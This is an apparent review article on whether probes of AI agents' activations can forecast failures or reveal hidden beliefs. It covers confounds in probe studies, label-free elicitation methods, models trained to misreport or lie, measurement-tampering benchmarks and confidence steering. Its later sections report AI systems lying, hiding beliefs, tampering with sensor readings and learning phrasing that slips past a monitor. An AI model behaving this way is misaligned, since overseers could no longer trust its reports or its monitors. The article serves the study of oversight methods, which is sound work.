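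The probes had a lower pooled AUROC than a predictor that used only the number of tokens so far, the logarithm of that number and the number of turns. This predictor beat the best probe by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. Length is probably predictive because it correlates with task difficulty. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified have longer runs and fail more often.

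A result near 0.51 doesn't prove that the activations contain nothing about the run. The Laguna estimate rests on 142 tasks with both outcomes and has a standard error of 0.0193. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs an effect of about 2.80 standard errors, which here means a within-task AUROC of

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554.

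A true value of 0.53 could easily have escaped notice, but one of 0.65 would almost certainly have shown up.

Failure was easier to predict later in a run and in weaker agents, though this evidence comes from behavioural predictors, not probes. In a collection of runs by 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.5 for the two strongest. That collection has only about 60 usable pairs per model, so the figures for single models are rough. Among the Llama models, the smallest reached 0.636 after ten turns and the largest 0.569. The models differ in more than capability, but the pattern suggests that strong agents would be harder to monitor this way.

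In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing tasks well helped far more. With two million tokens, Qwen solved about 167 tasks if it started with those that Laguna had solved most often relative to the tokens used, and 53 if it took them in turn. The simulation used each task's average token use, which nobody would know in advance for new tasks.

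### How both results can be true

A first-round probe can have both a pooled AUROC of 0.86 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50. The savings that Ruan and colleagues report don't show that the probe detects anything about the run either, because stopping runs of tasks that the agent almost always fails would save tokens even if it didn't. An overseer could save even more tokens by not starting those tasks.

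However, task difficulty may not fully explain the probe results in TextCraft and WebShop. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.90 in two rounds. The prompt included the request from the start, so difficulty evident from its wording can't account for the rise. Difficulty might still emerge later, for instance if searches for an unusual product go badly in every run. The later figures also exclude runs that finished early.

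The agents and tasks differ too. The runs in text environments used small models, whose failures may be easier to detect, and were limited to 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop. More than a third of these runs ended within two rounds, so the first round was a large part of the work. The coding runs typically lasted 39 to 55 steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by other coding agents and found that the decisive error came at a median of seven steps. If the same holds for Laguna and Qwen, most failing runs had not yet gone wrong when the probes were read after one, three or five turns. But more than half would have gone wrong by the tenth turn, when the probes were still close to chance.

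Ruan and colleagues ran each TextCraft task eight times and each WebShop task four times, so their data would allow a comparison between runs of the same task. No one has made that comparison yet, so we don't know how much of the early signal reflects the particular run rather than the task.

The same confound affects written reasoning. Earlier research reported that, after only four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether an answer would be correct. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt that probe on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published figure. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95 percent interval 0.466 to 0.527). On a separate set of 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each answer by how often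 the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score used no text from the question or the reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.873.

Bulut found a little information about individual attempts, mostly in three of the 22 problems, where probes fitted to each problem reached 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. A probe can therefore detect a distinctive kind of failure at once, even when it can't detect most failures that early. Small agents in a text game may fail in distinctive ways more often, for example by writing badly formed commands.

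Suppose that a few steps into a job, the agent puts its chance of success at 85 percent and the probe gives 40 percent. On the evidence so far, the probe's estimate is more likely to reflect jobs of this sort than this particular run. The agent might be right that this run is going well, or it might be as overconfident as agents usually are. If the job is safe to repeat, an overseer could run it several times and check whether the probe gives lower readings in the runs that fail. If the readings are no lower in those runs, the probe is measuring the job's difficulty.

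### Results of edits the agent has not made yet

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes to predict the state of the code instead of the final outcome. They recorded 22,714 runs by Laguna and Qwen on 1,231 tasks. After every edit, they tested the program and recorded whether it could be parsed or compiled, whether it passed all its tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke a test that used to pass. They used each result to label every step until the next edit. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues later reused some of these runs.

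The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 at detecting whether the current program passed all the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, the probe for Laguna reached 0.75 at detecting whether the program broke a test that used to pass. Such a break is the closest any of these studies comes to a side effect, because the agent's task is to fix one thing and the break is damage to another. But tests reveal this damage in minutes, so the result doesn't show that probes can detect effects that appear weeks later, such as a medicine shortage.

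Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the same labels several steps ahead. The table gives the probes' approximate AUROC for Laguna when predicting whether the program will pass all its tests.

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They interpret the scores above 0.5 as evidence that agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to about 25 steps in advance. If this interpretation is right, overseers could use a probe to detect a harmful change before the agent makes it.

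But task difficulty could produce much the same scores. Most runs on easy tasks end with a passing program and almost none on hard tasks do, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the label at any distance. Difficulty doesn't change during a run, which would explain why the scores level off slightly above chance and stay there out to 50 steps.

The labels also change rarely, since the median run has about 52 steps and only two edits, so the label 25 steps ahead is often the same as the current one. A probe that detects only the current program's state would therefore predict the "future" well, and its score would fall with distance as more edits intervened. The probe could also use how far the run has progressed, because a program can't start failing fewer tests until the agent has edited it, and the length of a run can be read from the activations almost perfectly.

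The controls in the study don't rule these explanations out. Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on shuffled labels and got an AUROC of 0.50, which shows that the original probes weren't just fitting noise. But shuffling breaks every link to the labels, including the one with task difficulty, so it can't show which link the probes used. They also tested the probes on new tasks, but signs of difficulty can carry over from one task to another. Probes trained on one benchmark and applied to the other reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78 for the two correctness labels, so they don't depend only on features specific to one set of tasks. This result also concerns the current program, and the probes could have achieved it by detecting general difficulty.

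A better test would compare runs of the same task at the same step, and count only cases where the label changes between the current step and the predicted one. Researchers could run this test on the recorded runs, which are public and include up to ten attempts per task. The near-chance results that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got from some of the same runs are only indirect evidence, because their probes predicted the final outcome and stopped at turn ten. Some anticipation over a few steps would be unsurprising, because an agent that has just written out its plan for a fix already has the next edit described in its context.

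### Forecasts and probe readings from the same run

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) gave three open coding models tasks on the command line, in databases and in Python, with up to ten turns each. One of their probes averages the activations from the end of each action in a run. The table compares its AUROC for the largest model (14 billion parameters) with those of two predictors based on word probabilities. The probe and both predictors learned from the same recorded outcomes, so the probe had no special advantage.

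| Predictor | Command line | Databases | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 48 features of the word probabilities over the run | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

In all nine combinations of model and task type, the best predictor used activations. But the researchers never asked the agents for a forecast. They also recorded only one run per task, so the AUROC only compares runs of different tasks, and the probe's lead could come entirely from better estimates of task difficulty.

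*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does include stated forecasts. A small agent gave its chance of success at every step in three text environments. Before further training, these forecasts had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. A measure of how undecided the model was between possible next words predicted success better in all three. That measure comes from the model's output probabilities, so it isn't a probe reading.

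A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same runs. Long runs tend to be failing, so the step number alone is a strong baseline. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a predictor that used only the step number.

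No known study takes a self-forecast and a probe reading from the same agent at the same moment in a run. The closest earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite, a 2024 study by Mahaut and colleagues, compared the two on shared questions, but the models only answered questions and took no actions. Companies may have made the comparison on their own agents without publishing it, and outsiders can't probe closed models. Comparing the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected with the probe results for Laguna and Qwen can't replace such a study, because the models, tasks and moments of asking all differ. It is therefore unknown how often an agent's forecasts and a probe disagree during real work, or which is usually right.

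The missing experiment could use existing methods. Researchers could pause a run, save the activations and ask a copy of the agent for its forecast, so that the question doesn't disturb the work. They would repeat each task several times and score the forecast and the probe's output within each task. They would also have to define the outcome precisely, so that the forecast and the probe's labels refer to the same event.

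It would take many runs. To detect a within-task AUROC of 0.53 instead of 0.554, the standard error has to fall from 0.0193 to about 0.0107. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, that requires about 460 tasks with both outcomes, where Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142. Tasks that the agent nearly always solves contribute little unless it attempts them many times. If an agent succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is

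1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

For q = 0.9, that is 34 percent with four attempts and 65 percent with ten.

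## Belief extraction without labels and models trained to misreport

Almost every probe so far learned from recorded outcomes, such as whether code passed its tests. If the hospital never traces a shortage to the new ordering rules, it will record the change as harmless, and a probe trained on its records will learn to make the same mistake. A probe trained on experts' verdicts could instead learn to imitate a human observer.

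Some researchers have therefore tried to find what a model believes without using any labels. To test such a method, they need cases where the model answers wrongly and they know the truth. Several teams have created these cases by training models to misreport.

### Looking for answers that don't contradict each other

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that obeys this rule. Applied to a set of database changes, it would work like this:

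1. Write the question "Will this change cause data loss?" twice for each change, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts amount to "the change will cause data loss" and its negation. Run the model on both and save the activations of the last token.
2. Normalise. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe that detected only the last word could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text 0. It would never contradict itself, and it would predict data loss for every change. To remove this difference, subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
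3. Turn each normalised vector h into a probability with p = sigmoid(w·h + b), as an ordinary linear probe does. Call the result p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
4. Choose the w and b that make the average of this loss small:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

5. Predict data loss with probability ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

The loss's consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the loss also has a confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near zero. The table shows the loss for one change under four possible probes.

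| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | Predicted chance of data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects data loss | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rejects both texts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Expects no data loss | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The first and last probes have the same loss and make opposite predictions. CCS can sort the changes into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is dangerous. Burns and colleagues scored the method using whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions. This requires labels, though they also describe a way to do without them in principle.

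The confidence term causes another difficulty for forecasts. Suppose the change really has a 40 percent chance of causing data loss. A probe that gives 0.4 and 0.6 has a CCS loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0 and 1 has a CCS loss of 0. This makes sense for settled facts, which are either true or false. But it means that a CCS reading of 0.95 doesn't show that the model considers a future event nearly certain, so an overseer shouldn't compare it directly with a self-forecast.

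Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. On average, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often. A probe trained on labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. These averages leave out one model that had been trained on most of the question sets. Rewording the prompt affected CCS about half as much as it affected the models' own answers.

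The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to see whether the models would continue the pattern. Most didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe and the model's answers disagreed more because the prompt had made the answers worse, and an overseer would hope to catch cases like this.

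### Other features satisfy the same rule

CCS relies on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions is. Take any such feature h, for instance h = 1 if a database change has an odd ticket number and h = 0 if it has an even one. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

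[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Its prediction is ½(h + h) = h. The probe has the lowest possible loss and predicts data loss for every change with an odd ticket number.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. Any probe can be made to reproduce any list of yes-or-no answers by replacing both of its probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its prediction differs from the list. The new probe has the same loss as the old one, provided the loss is first corrected for a slight bias towards low probabilities.

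The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to detect odd ticket numbers, and training may never find that solution. What CCS finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether truth is the feature that stands out.

In one experiment, half of the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Label-free methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. Two methods simpler than CCS mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number did so perfectly.

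In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, on whether the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was again random, and the probes recovered it instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. In a third experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general outlook, which affected how she would classify texts about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes learned Alice's answer.

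Agents often work with text full of other people's opinions. If the ticket for a table merge mentions that the team leader considers the merge safe, CCS might recover the team leader's view. The reading could then differ from the agent's forecast without reflecting what the agent expects.

### Removing the distraction

A probe that compares the two texts of a pair may still detect "Banana", even though the word appears in both and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Models seem to give some combinations of features their own direction, for example "exactly one of 'positive' and 'Banana' is present". That combination changes between the two texts, and it changes in opposite directions for prompts with "Banana" and prompts with "Shed", so a probe can use it to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

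Their remedy starts by averaging the activations of the two texts in each pair. The final word and the truth of the statement differ between the texts, so their effects should roughly cancel in the average, while the effect of "Banana" remains. An algorithm then groups similar averages, and the researchers apply the normalisation step within each group separately. The table shows the accuracy of label-free probes on Mistral-7B. The principal-component method takes the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most.

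| Distraction and method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation by group | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's stated opinion was less distracting than in the earlier study. They couldn't reproduce the result of the experiment about her general outlook on any of the three models they tried, and ordinary CCS did well on all three. The problem is real, but its size depends on the model.

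Normalising by group doesn't help determine whose knowledge the probe has found. On a set of claims that includes many common misconceptions, CCS was 66 percent accurate when the prompt simply asked whether an answer was true and 76 percent accurate when it introduced the answers of a careful Professor Smith. With normalisation by group, the figures were almost the same, at 65 and 76 percent. If an agent's prompt describes a cautious engineer, a probe might similarly recover what that engineer would think.

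Normalisation might also remove the difference between true and false texts along with the distraction. If every change in a group is safe, then every "Yes" text in the group is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting the two averages should remove that difference too. An overseer would often have such groups, because most of what an agent does is harmless.

### Asking for labels that fit together

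The label-free method with the best results to date doesn't use a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that a model finds coherent as a whole. They call this internal coherence maximisation. For a set of statements xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions).

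The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every statement the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search starts with about eight randomly labelled statements. It then picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled statements, and repairs any contradictions. The search always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), which lets it recover from early mistakes. T shrinks as the search goes on, so it becomes less likely to keep such changes. The researchers then train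 the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Trained on labels from the search | Trained on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct answers in the first two rows and the judgements of single crowd workers in the third. Wen and colleagues suspected a leak of the real labels because the results were so good, and one of them repeated the work with separate code and a different model. They also tested the model on picking which of two blog posts a man had written, a task it does better than people. People were right about 60 percent of the time. The model was right 79.7 percent of the time with labels from the search and 80.5 percent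 with correct labels.

The method did no better than chance when the model had no way to guess the preference, which was the researchers' rule that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits both results, in which the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Truth about arithmetic has a short description for a model that has read a great deal of mathematics, while the researchers' arbitrary preference about poems does not.

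Labels for "a reviewer would approve this change" could be about as coherent as labels for "this change is safe", which is a problem for an overseer. Wen and colleagues also mostly used pretrained models with no further training. Their results concern what such a model can work out about a question, not what an agent expects from an action it is about to take.

### Tests built to make these methods fail

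Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual question sets were too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they tested CCS, the principal-component method and a method similar to Wen's search that needs less compute. They also tested a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on harder subjects.

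Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers then asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

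A second set of tests used training data in which nearly all the examples were of one kind. With only correct solutions to mathematics problems, CCS did much worse than with a balanced set, but with only incorrect solutions it did as well or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. If normalisation removes truth along with the final word, training on all-correct or all-incorrect examples should do about equal harm.

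The test closest to an agent's work used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no label-free method distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers used none of those examples, and it reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. A few reliable labels on an easy subject therefore worked better than a large unlabelled set, at least for the larger model. But the unsafe commands were deliberately malicious, and recognising them is different from foreseeing accidental harm.

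Finally, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle of the scale. But every method that used no labels for the task spread its scores for opinions nearly as widely as its scores for mathematics. An overseer who asked about a consequence that the model couldn't foresee might still get a confident reading.

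Combining several methods helped on some tests but not reliably. Without labels, users get no warning when a method has picked up the wrong feature, so Canavan and colleagues worry that a failure could stay hidden until it causes serious harm. Preparing the test data also takes human judgement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that CCS still needs sets of clear positive and negative cases, which a vague phrase such as "cause problems for customers" doesn't supply.

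### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

If researchers train a model to give false answers under a known condition, they know exactly when its answers will be false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, a model trained this way accepts a sum in a "Bob" prompt only if its first digit is one too high. They used 12 sets of questions and eight base models, which gave 96 quirky models.

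The main experiment trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can check easy cases but needs answers on hard ones where the model is unreliable. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and what the model is about to say are the same, so a probe could learn either, and testing it on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned.

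To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of a gap each one closed. The bottom of the gap is the AUROC, judged against the truth, of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The top is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, and therefore recovered

(0.79 − 0.53)/(0.87 − 0.53) = 0.76

of the gap, or 75 percent before rounding. When the difficulty of the questions stayed the same and only the name changed, the best method recovered 89 percent.

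| Probing method | Training data | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on paired statements | Alice's easy questions, labelled | 75% |
| Linear probe on the question alone | Alice's easy questions, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, including Bob's | 15% |
| Principal component | All questions, including Bob's | 36% |

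The last two rows show a weakness of label-free methods. Their appeal is that they can train on questions nobody can answer, but including those questions made them much worse. CCS improved when it was trained on easy questions where the model's answers were truthful, and an overseer could have had labels for those questions anyway.

Results also varied considerably around these averages. The best method recovered 92 percent of the gap on judging the tone of reviews but only 40 percent on science questions. Probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answer instead of the truth, which may mean that the model's output was already determined by that point. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions lowered the share of the gap recovered from 87 to 83 percent for the best method and from 67 percent to about zero for CCS.

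The team also tried an alarm that learned the usual pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases that departed from it, without identifying the true answer. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It might have been reacting to the name alone, but it did worse on the three sets where training had hardly changed the answers for Bob, so it was probably responding at least partly to the change in behaviour.

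Probing may be easier in quirky models than in an agent. The same network is trained to answer as both Alice and Bob, which may encourage it to compute the correct answer in a form it can use for either. The truth might be harder to find in a model that only ever answered as Bob. The questions also all concern things like sums, cities and reviews, where the answer is already fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a probe could still read a model's expectation about an uncertain future when the model misreports it.

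### When the sensors are wrong

A false record of what happened is closer to the hospital's problem. If the ordering agent could alter the stock counts that trigger the shortage alarm, the counts could show enough medicine even when the shelf was empty. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built sets of cases to test whether such tampering can be detected from the model itself.

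As Mallen and colleagues describe the design, the models learn to predict stand-ins for an outcome, which serve as sensor readings. Researchers then train probes, or the model itself, on cases where the stand-ins are accurate, and test whether the trained probes or model still track the real outcome when the stand-ins are wrong. For the hospital, this would mean training a probe on weeks when staff had counted the shelves by hand and applying it to weeks when nobody had.

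Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement, and Roger and colleagues say that nobody has yet built datasets that closely match real-world tampering. One reason to expect hidden knowledge to be easier to recover from quirky models is that they are trained on the true outcome, through Alice, while the models here are not.

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the paper, argues that tampering may be considerably easier to detect than an arbitrary piece of hidden knowledge. A later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, compares it with the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and again considers tampering the more promising case. One plausible reason is that the overseer has a single, precise question, whether the reading matches the thing it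 measures. That question would cover a false stock count, but not a shortage in a ward that has no stock count.

### Does a model trained to misreport know that it is misreporting?

A quirky model that gives false answers may not be deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar model, trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and think it is probably carrying out a learned response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. This kind of training changes what a model does, but may or may not change its beliefs. Some of the quirky prompts also don't ask for the truth. One asks whether Bob thinks that a certain city is the capital of a region. If Bob wrongly thinks it is, "yes" accurately reports his opinion, and a probe reading of "no" doesn't show that the model lied.

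Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked for better test cases. They count a model as lying only if it says something false while believing it to be false. They examined seven families of publicly available models trained to keep secrets and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a detector doesn't flag a lie in such a model, it may have missed one, or the model may not have been lying.

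They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only responses where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model believes that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. When asked for the French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine verb form. The French test questions weren't part of its training, which suggests that it holds the belief more generally and hasn't just learned a denial. Across such tests, the models built on the newer of two base models used the gender they had learned 78 percent of the time.

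Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. They retrained the detectors for each model, so outdated probes don't explain the results. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
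|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Word probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe in the first row still had a useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.75, but it looks useless because its cut-off was in the wrong place for the trained models. The researchers had set the cut-off to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. An overseer would need confirmed lies from the same model to correct it.

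Training doesn't explain every failure. The probe on the answer and the word-probability method also did badly when a model got the gender secret from a prompt instead of from training, so this kind of lie seems to be hard for them either way. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so its later drop probably comes from the training.

These results look much worse than those for quirky models, but the two studies tested probes on different tasks. The quirky-model probes were trained to separate true statements from false ones, then tested on the same sort of statement with a different name attached. Most of the lie detectors were trained on lies about simple facts, then tested on a model's denials about its own behaviour. An agent that misstates its chance of causing a shortage would be more like the second case, since an overseer is unlikely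 to have examples of the same agent answering the same kind of question honestly.

A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. That figure overstates how well it performs, because Cooney and colleagues had chosen responses where the reasoning revealed the belief. They consider this problem circular and hard to avoid. Researchers must detect what a model believes before they can confirm that it is lying, so their test cases can include only lies that some method can already detect. Smith and colleagues make the related point that labels based on written reasoning would count any deception the model doesn't write out as honesty.

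Misreporting can also arise without anyone teaching it directly. Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, so the monitor did not catch the preference. Because the task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues expect that the model picked up a habit of phrasing that earned more reward, rather than planning to evade the monitor, but they say that only further investigation could settle it.

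Censored models, which their developers trained to withhold or misstate certain information, also give false answers that nobody created for testing detectors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that one of the best ways to spot these answers was to ask the same model whether its response had been truthful. Probes also worked, and needed less compute because they didn't require long written replies. Training had evidently taught the models what to say about the censored subjects, but not to stand by it when questioned. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to lie often admit it when asked, but don't expect more capable models with a reason to hide something to do the same.

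## Whether the internal state drives words and actions

A probe can recover true information from a model's activations that the model never uses. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could decode both the confidence a model would state and whether its answer was right from the activations at many tokens in a prompt. But changing the activations at some of those tokens did not affect the stated confidence.

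A good test score therefore can't show that the model relies on what a probe has found, and that reliance is one of the conditions for calling a state a belief. Researchers can check for it by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's words or actions change. They can also leave the network alone, offer the model choices where the best option depends on a probability, and work out which probability it is acting on. Three studies from March 2026 look inside models for the source of their confidence, two of them by much the same team at Google DeepMind.

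### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues asked whether a model works out the confidence it states only when someone asks for it, or as it finishes the answer, to be looked up later. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, followed by a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so any confidence signal in its activations at the line break straight after the answer must have formed before the model reached the request.

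They looked for such a signal using a technique called steering. They subtracted the average activation in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, then added the difference to the activations in new cases or subtracted it from them. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the reply also worked, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

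They also swapped activations between cases. Moving the line-break activation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had less effect, so the line-break activation encoded more than the content of the answer.

Finally, they stopped the last token from drawing on the question and answer, which changed about 10 percent of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21 percent when the prompt was short. With a longer prompt, the same change had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

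The experiments suggest that the model forms a confidence signal as it finishes an answer and retrieves it when asked how confident it is. The signal reflects more than how fluently the answer came out. Activations at the line break explained 38 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words together explained 10 percent. The pattern was similar in a smaller model and mostly held in one that reasons in writing.

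A model's stated confidence can reflect a real internal state, though not necessarily an accurate one. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. An overseer who chose a probe's position by test score alone might pick a token that has no effect on the model's words. These answers were also a few words long and already finished, whereas an agent forecasting a medicine shortage may have no finished answer near which a confidence signal could form.

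### Whether confidence affects decisions

An internal signal could determine the confidence a model states without affecting anything else. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether confidence also affects a model's decision to answer a question or pass.

The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7 percent correctly. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for passing, and warned that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o passed on 56.6 percent and got 69.1 percent of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would pass on. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty or the other predictors they tested. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or pass when its confidence was about 77 percent.

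The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B because steering requires access to the network. Without steering, the model skipped 28.2 percent of the questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and strong steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 percent with strong low-confidence steering and 53.7 percent with strong high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the model steered towards high confidence was attempting questions it would otherwise have skipped.

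The researchers attributed 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence away from passing and towards the real options, and 26 percent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. I would not put much weight on this split.

 

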